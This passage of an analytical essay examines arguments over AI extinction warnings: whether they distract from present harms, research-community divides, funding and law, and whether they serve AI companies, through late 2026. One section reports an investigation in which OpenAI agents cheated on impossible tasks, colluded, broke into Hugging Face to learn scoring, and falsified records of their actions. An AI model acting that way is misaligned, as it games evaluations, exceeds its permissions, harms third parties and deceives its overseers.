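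| Their impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small *p* means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the *p*-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

Six of the seven estimates point against the distraction argument, though only one of the six is clearly different from zero. The seventh, a fall of 0.42 points in May, is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In June, with a larger sample, the same question showed a small rise. The unadjusted *p*-value of 0.45 implies that the true effect in June was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. So seeing extinction headlines once might slightly reduce how serious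 people think present harms are, but a large reduction is unlikely.

Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of a catastrophe about the same as that of the immediate harms. Anyone who took a question about human extinction literally would surely have rated its impact higher, so these ratings may be a poor measure of what people think is at stake.

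A more important limit of the experiments is that participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, while the critics were complaining about months or years of coverage. Participants also rated each danger on its own scale, so they could express concern about extinction without lowering their concern about bias. In ordinary life, a front-page story about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests, and then readers never hear about the arrests. The experiments couldn't detect this effect because they asked everyone about immediate harms, which reminded even those who had read only about extinction that these harms existed.

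On the forum LessWrong, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the result to mean that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is similarly cautious in its review of research, and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators as open questions.

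Warnings of extinction may also distract the public less than either side supposed. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that they have not mobilised people, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger with their own lives. The Centre for Future Generations, which helped to write it, reports a test of messages on 1,063 people and concludes that concern grows when the message is about nearer things, such as jobs and children. If that is right, someone who mainly fears extinction has a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

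### Researchers' time

Two recent studies measured how far apart the AI safety and AI ethics communities have grown. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used lists of typical words, and then a language model, to pick out the 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both.

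They then looked at co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. If the 1,233 pure safety authors and 1,003 pure ethics authors had chosen partners from both groups at random, the figure would have been about 50 per cent, so researchers do tend to work with their own side. But 2,328 of the authors, just over half, had used vocabulary from both lists and counted as mixed, so many people work somewhere between the two groups.

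Roytburg and Miller also stress that very few people link the two sides. One per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a safety researcher with an ethics researcher. But in their control, which shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. In any science a few people have very many co-authors, and most chains run through them. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent after shuffling.

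Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers discuss each other's fields at all. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including many that safety laboratories had released outside conferences. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it dealt with the other field and one for how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

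By this measure, 95.4 per cent of the papers were "disengaged". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension, but the scores can't show whether anyone refused. Someone writing about racial bias in face recognition usually has no reason to mention loss of control, yet the paper would still count as disengaged. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, they agreed only moderately with the model at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found them convincing.

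In 72 of the remaining 163 papers, the researchers mention both fields' concerns without connecting them, and in 59 they try to connect them. In only 32, or about 0.9 per cent of the whole collection, do they attack the other side's way of seeing things. Such attacks were more than four times as common among ethics papers as among safety papers but rare in both, so the quarrel that newspapers covered heavily in 2023 hardly appears in the research.

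The two communities also study many of the same problems, often without reading each other's work. Both want to know why a system produced a particular answer. Ethics researchers want to explain the decision to the person the system turned down, while safety researchers more often want to monitor and control what the system does next. Both study faulty tests of AI systems, weak governance and the difficulty of learning people's values. Occasionally one side's remedy makes the other's problem worse. One paper in the collection notes that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models against marginalised groups.

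None of this shows that the safety community took researchers away from the ethics community, since both can grow while ignoring each other. Testing the claim about time would require following individual researchers to see what they gave up when they took up long-term safety. The differences in training suggest that many would never have studied fairness anyway. A mathematician who stopped working on loss of control might well go back to making AI more capable. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. The technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines and valued research on human subjects less. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to unite the two fields, so they probably missed the researchers least interested in the other field.

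### Money and laws

There is little evidence about money. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that private funding and lobbying may be the main drivers of the hostility, but they left both out of their study. Companies seldom disclose what they spend on either kind of research, and a grant for research on how to explain AI systems' decisions could count as both.

Money for work on AI's present harms was growing in 2023, the year when warnings of extinction were loudest. In April the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on the most advanced models, which became its AI Safety Institute. In November ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, with workers' rights and democracy among their priorities. These announcements do not look like a simple transfer of money from one side to the other. In a quieter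 year the foundations might have given more, or they might have given less because AI would not have been in the news.

The distraction argument also depends on where the safety money would otherwise have gone. Much of it came from effective altruists, who had usually weighed AI safety against malaria nets and pandemic prevention. Without their concern about superintelligence, most would probably not have funded audits of court software. The argument is stronger for public funders and general foundations, which do choose between long-term safety and present harms.

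Laws offer somewhat better evidence. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the public had heard much about extinction from AI, and aimed it mainly at present harms. The draft banned some practices, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict conditions on software for hiring, credit and policing. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators kept these rules and added others for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. The Act became law in 2024.

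Some of the critics had asked for that addition. MediaWell records a policy brief in which Gebru, Hanna, Myers West and others, supported by more than 50 people and institutions, argued that general-purpose AI carries serious risks and that the Act must not exempt it. The Future of Life Institute also lobbied against an exemption, so the two camps helped each other on this law, although they disagreed about why the models were dangerous.

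In November 2025 the Commission moved to postpone the strict rules on hiring, credit and similar uses. Companies had complained about the burden, and the technical standards they needed were late, so the delay need not be a result of the distraction that Myers West had feared. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests a general reason for such retreats, which is that organised interests largely decide the outcome when the public cares little about an issue. In the United States the technology lobby and the Trump administration both favour fast development, so one would expect weak rules on present harms whether or not anybody talks about extinction.

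The distraction argument is strongest where an agenda has limited space. Britain devoted its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to the most advanced models. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals protested that it had shut out the workers and communities whom AI affected most. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. The institute was clearly dropping a present harm, but the priorities it favoured instead included fraud, cyberattacks and images of child abuse, which are also present harms.

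Roytburg and Miller see the same pattern in international documents. They complain that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely left out bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics omitted catastrophes. This is a little unfair to the report, which has sections on bias, jobs and privacy.

### Mollick's complaint

The argument continued into November 2026, when Mills interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, for Axios (Mills 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). Mollick said that "obviously" people should worry about the apocalypse, but that he was worried about a thousand other things "that are already going to happen". He wanted governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He also wanted people to discuss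 the benefits, since a technology that was damaging schools might also give every child a tutor. He thought that if all the panic was about extinction, people would be unable to talk about anything else.

Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the strongest version of the claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. Their participants still worried about other harms after reading about extinction, and jobs remained near the top of their concerns. But Mollick was talking about what governments, companies and journalists spend their time on, which the experiments did not measure. The experiments also date from the first half of 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and made loss of control news rather than a forecast. The public may respond differently now.

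Mollick gave no figures either. A researcher could count the news stories and parliamentary debates about jobs or bias in the weeks before and after a prominent warning about extinction, and see whether the number fell. Mills opened the interview with a question about existential risk, and most of the conversation was then about jobs and companies, but the headline was still about doomsday.

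## 2023 to 2026: whether the warnings serve the companies that make them

In 2015 critics such as Dylan Matthews suspected that programmers and rich investors believed in the dangers of AI because the idea suited their class. Some also accused them of wanting money, but there was little to be made. By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were giving the same warnings, and critics asked what the companies gained from them.

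### Baptists and bootleggers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI systems. That October Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thought they were spreading fear of extinction to get laws that would hold it back. Yann LeCun accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules are bent to favour the companies they are meant to restrain. He still holds this view, and TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington State, quotes him calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because people will get all their information through AI.

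A costly rule can help a large company that has to obey it. If a licence cost $20 million a year in testing and legal fees, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend 50%. But the objectors had interests too. LeCun, for example, worked for Meta, which gave its models away and stood to lose from licensing.

In a 2023 essay that Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* describes as widely read, the investor Marc Andreessen, who backs AI start-ups, compared campaigners for AI rules to the supporters of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it did harm, while bootleggers wanted a ban so they could profit from selling it illegally. Andreessen disliked both groups, but his comparison shows why the sincerity of a warning doesn't settle whether it serves companies,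 since the bootleggers would have profited even if every Baptist had been honest and right about drink.

A simpler accusation is that the warnings are hype, because an AI able to kill everyone also sounds able to do useful work for a company. By autumn 2026 writers on the left and the right were making one charge or the other. Marx, in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, told the left-leaning readers of Zeteo to treat the industry's warnings with caution. On the right, Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argued that large firms can absorb the cost of rules and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can.

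### A break-in and a resignation

Until the summer of 2026 the companies were mostly warning about things that had not happened. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible by mistake. They looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored, although they recognised it was outside their assignment. Some also experimented with falsifying records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records the investigators checked.

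METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also admitted that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of the wording. These pressures would tend to make the report milder, so it gives little support to the claim that OpenAI staged or exaggerated the incident to advertise its models.

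The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argued that the agents were still under human control, and that their handlers had encouraged them and then stopped paying attention. People did set the faulty tasks and fail to notice what followed. But OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart and had not asked them to attack anyone, so it is odd to describe them as under control.

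On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Two days later Coxon's posts had 142 million views, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which called him a low-level employee who had worked there for four months. Before joining Anthropic, he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

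Coxon was not alone. Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that in late July more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition calling for a way to slow the pace of development. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, said there was a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

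### Amodei asks for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, the head of Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI's help in building its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

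He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. As later steps, he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a similar agreement with authoritarian states. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

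Amodei wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Ng had given much the same reason in 2015 for not working on evil AI. Amodei's argument is odd because he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which found plenty to study in far simpler systems. However, researchers can study weak systems without a pause.

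The timing gave cynics grounds for suspicion. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead, and a slowdown that applied to everyone would preserve their lead. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) repeated a joke that retitled Amodei's essay "We Must Regulate My Competition".

A company that slows down alone, however, gives its rivals time to catch up. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called the delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six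 weeks would be half of it. The hype theory doesn't explain well why a company would accept such a real disadvantage, although Anthropic imposed it on itself and can end it when it likes.

Anthropic also bars each new frontier model from working on its successors for its first 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even if training took no time, that rule would allow only four to six generations of models a year.

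### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people or causing losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. The draft would also override some state laws.

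Safety advocates were among the angriest critics. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everybody. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, which gave regulators much more power to write rules and to shut models down in an emergency.

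Bullock also offered the innocent explanation that someone who takes safety seriously might still distrust this particular government with such powers. Anthropic had reason to, because the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The draft would have made a repeat much harder. But a company that simply disliked regulation would have wanted the same clauses.

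The draft exempts start-ups, so it is unlikely to crush them as Ng and LeCun had predicted. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework on which Anthropic based the draft applies only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, nevertheless complained that the definition of a frontier model would cover much of Silicon Valley, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026). The better-founded complaint is that a company helped to write mild rules for itself, which is regulatory capture in the ordinary sense.

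Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded within two days. He promised to revise the wording on state laws, which he called not precise enough, and to reconsider the thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reprints Cimino's explanation that the draft left out some ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay, because they were too new to put into legal language. Amodei's second essay went much further than the draft. The table draws on CNA, Hot Air and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

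| | Draft bill, October | Amodei's proposals, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, through an administrative process |
| What it can block | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| When | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | "Unacceptable risk" |
| Limit on AI building AI | None | A possible wait of 60 to 90 days |

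Publishing an essay is easier than backing a bill, so what Anthropic's lobbyists support next will be a better test. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Scott Alexander's defence

The day before the leak, Alexander (2026) called all such stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argued that independent experts are as concerned as company employees, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly stupid.

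He is largely right about the independent experts. He cites Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of whom he says are academics. Of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, only LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company. Several people also gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million.

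The claim "just as concerned" is harder to support. Alexander gives no separate figures for companies and universities, and in interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. Alexander also writes that Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, although Hinton worked for Google until 2023. Whistleblowers can benefit too. Big Technology, an industry newsletter, points to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups, but adds that these don't invalidate their warnings.

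Company staff also disagree with one another. The BBC asked several people who had worked at companies including OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind about the latest warnings, and some replied "Lol" and "Haaaaaa". Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, which retells the BBC's report in Albanian, says that a former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought the alarm exaggerated because it lacked detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, saw no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that kill people. Rishub Jain, who spent seven years at DeepMind and now runs a safety research company, said that people in the industry had talked about the idea for years and had not suddenly become afraid. These few interviews can't show how common such views are, but they are evidence against both Coxon's sweeping phrase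 "the people building AI" and the idea that employees are repeating a company script.

The argument from the leaders' earlier statements is strong, and Alexander could have made it stronger. He dates Amodei's interest to the meeting with MIRI in 2013, but Amodei had already discussed the danger with Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011, when he did not work in AI. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, Amodei told interviewers that he feared an arms race and hoped to get companies to cooperate. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Outsiders such as Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom told the extinction story before the industry did, so Ball (2026) is wrong to say in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry itself imposed it.

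But Alexander is wrong to call these "the exact same warnings". In 2011 Amodei wasn't sure that there was a bomb to defuse, and in 2013 he found one of Yudkowsky's main examples implausible. He has since become far more alarmed, and also far richer. The evidence since 2013 could explain his alarm without the money, but his early views can't prove that it does. They are also no evidence about the bill, because someone can honestly fear a technology and still prefer rules that suit his company.

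Good evidence supports the claim that a plot would be stupid. In September Axios described the companies as "in full panic" that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. Big Technology wrote that if the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also helped to found Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against supporters of AI regulation, which would make little sense if OpenAI were plotting to get itself regulated.

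Even if it is foolish for a company to promote itself by warning about its own work, a company might still try it, and the strategy has not obviously failed. Hot Air reports that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, after warning in a leaked prospectus that its work could pose "existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and investors may have bought the shares for the revenue. The valuation therefore shows that the warnings did not put investors off, but not that they attracted them.

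### Sincere but mistaken

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, complain in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that nearly everyone sees the people raising the alarm as either good or evil geniuses. They think the warnings are sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety. They expect AI to be about as important as the Industrial Revolution, and think it makes existing dangers worse but is not a new kind of danger.

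Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments neglect rare disasters and that effective altruists deserve credit for saying so. In 2019 experts estimated that preparing for a pandemic would cost one or two dollars per person a year in most countries, and governments did not pay for it even after Covid. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that Amodei's fear for the internet deserves study. But they disagree about the remedy. They want society to become more resilient to cyberattacks and epidemics, and don't expect alignment to solve those problems.

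Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the warnings do harm because a warped media environment favours speculation over well-founded dangers. The attack on Hugging Face drew few headlines because hacks are common and this one hurt no ordinary person, while Coxon's prediction of extinction drew far more. But Coxon cited the attack as a warning, so his fame may have spread the news of it. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also suggest that people who read about extinction still worry about other harms.

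Gary Marcus, who sat on the Montreal panel with Ng and LeCun in 2015, reached a harsher verdict two days after Coxon resigned. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that people at the companies mean what they say, and finds it terrifying that they carry on anyway. He doubts that they understand anything beyond their technical work. He also argues that nobody has convincingly explained how a clever machine with bad intentions would manage to kill every human being. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, similarly calls such forecasts "prophecies" that rest on assumptions nobody can test.

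This is a serious gap, especially in claims about 2030. But Amodei's argument for slowing down doesn't depend on filling it, because a botnet that cripples the internet would be bad enough.

Marcus also argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more every time someone says that AI will kill us all. He gives no figures to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the products, but there is some historical support for his argument. Fear of AI helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and effective altruists put money into both. A commenter under Akash's forum post *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race".

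Marcus rejects predictions of doom, but he is not an ally of the industry. In October he called for more regulation, saying that neither self-policing nor the White House's framework was enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

### New allies

The risk of human extinction from AI had become a party-political issue. On 14 September President Trump called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press, and he rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. In early November he softened his tone, telling Reuters that he didn't mind guardrails. Two weeks later, however, Bloomberg reported him telling foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

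Some of Trump's supporters disagreed with him. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September, his former strategist Steve Bannon appeared alongside Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator. Bannon dislikes the technology companies' power and worries about jobs, children and religion. The two men agreed on restricting AI and holding AI companies accountable, but on little else. Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted a slower pace, a national regulator and no American AI technology for China. Coxon had planned to appear but withdrew.

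These alliances don't follow the divisions of 2015. Sanders shares the AI ethics community's suspicion of large companies and the safety community's fear of superintelligence. On the other side, Andreessen and Brockman jointly fund campaigns against regulation, even though Brockman's chief executive had endorsed Amodei's call.

### Who understood the politics

Safety advocates expected that serious warnings would eventually bring people together. In 2013 Amodei and Karnofsky thought this would be fairly easy, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard. It took another 13 years, a real incident and a resignation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that even then, only about half a per cent of Americans in Gallup's polls named AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Many people say they are worried about AI when asked, but few vote on it.

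According to The Washington Times (2026), Coxon thought that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American companies more feasible, but that the United States was still not on course to prevent a global race. The reaction in China supports his second point. The state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

The safety community's donors and researchers made their worst political judgement when they hoped that careful people at the leading companies would set an example, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". His critics had long said that good intentions would not survive competition, and he now wants laws to slow the race. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies still exaggerate how much they depend on each other. According to SMARTmania,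 he says they could stop on their own.

The critics misjudged the safety community in turn. Its members led the attack on Anthropic's bill, which a front for the companies should have welcomed, and got a promise of changes within days. The community does have personal ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, once MIRI's most thorough critic, now works there and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Hot Air treats such connections as proof that Anthropic would control its own inspectors. The first evaluators Anthropic named come from Faculty, which the consultancy Accenture owns, and more than 100 people who work in AI have signed a letter asking for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

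Ng and LeCun feared that talk of extinction would produce laws against open-source AI. In the United States it has so far produced competing bills and a lot of lobbying. When Amodei published his second essay, Congressman Greg Casar, who has written a bill with Sanders to ban superintelligence, replied: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." By early December Congress had not passed the Casar-Sanders bill or any other on frontier AI.
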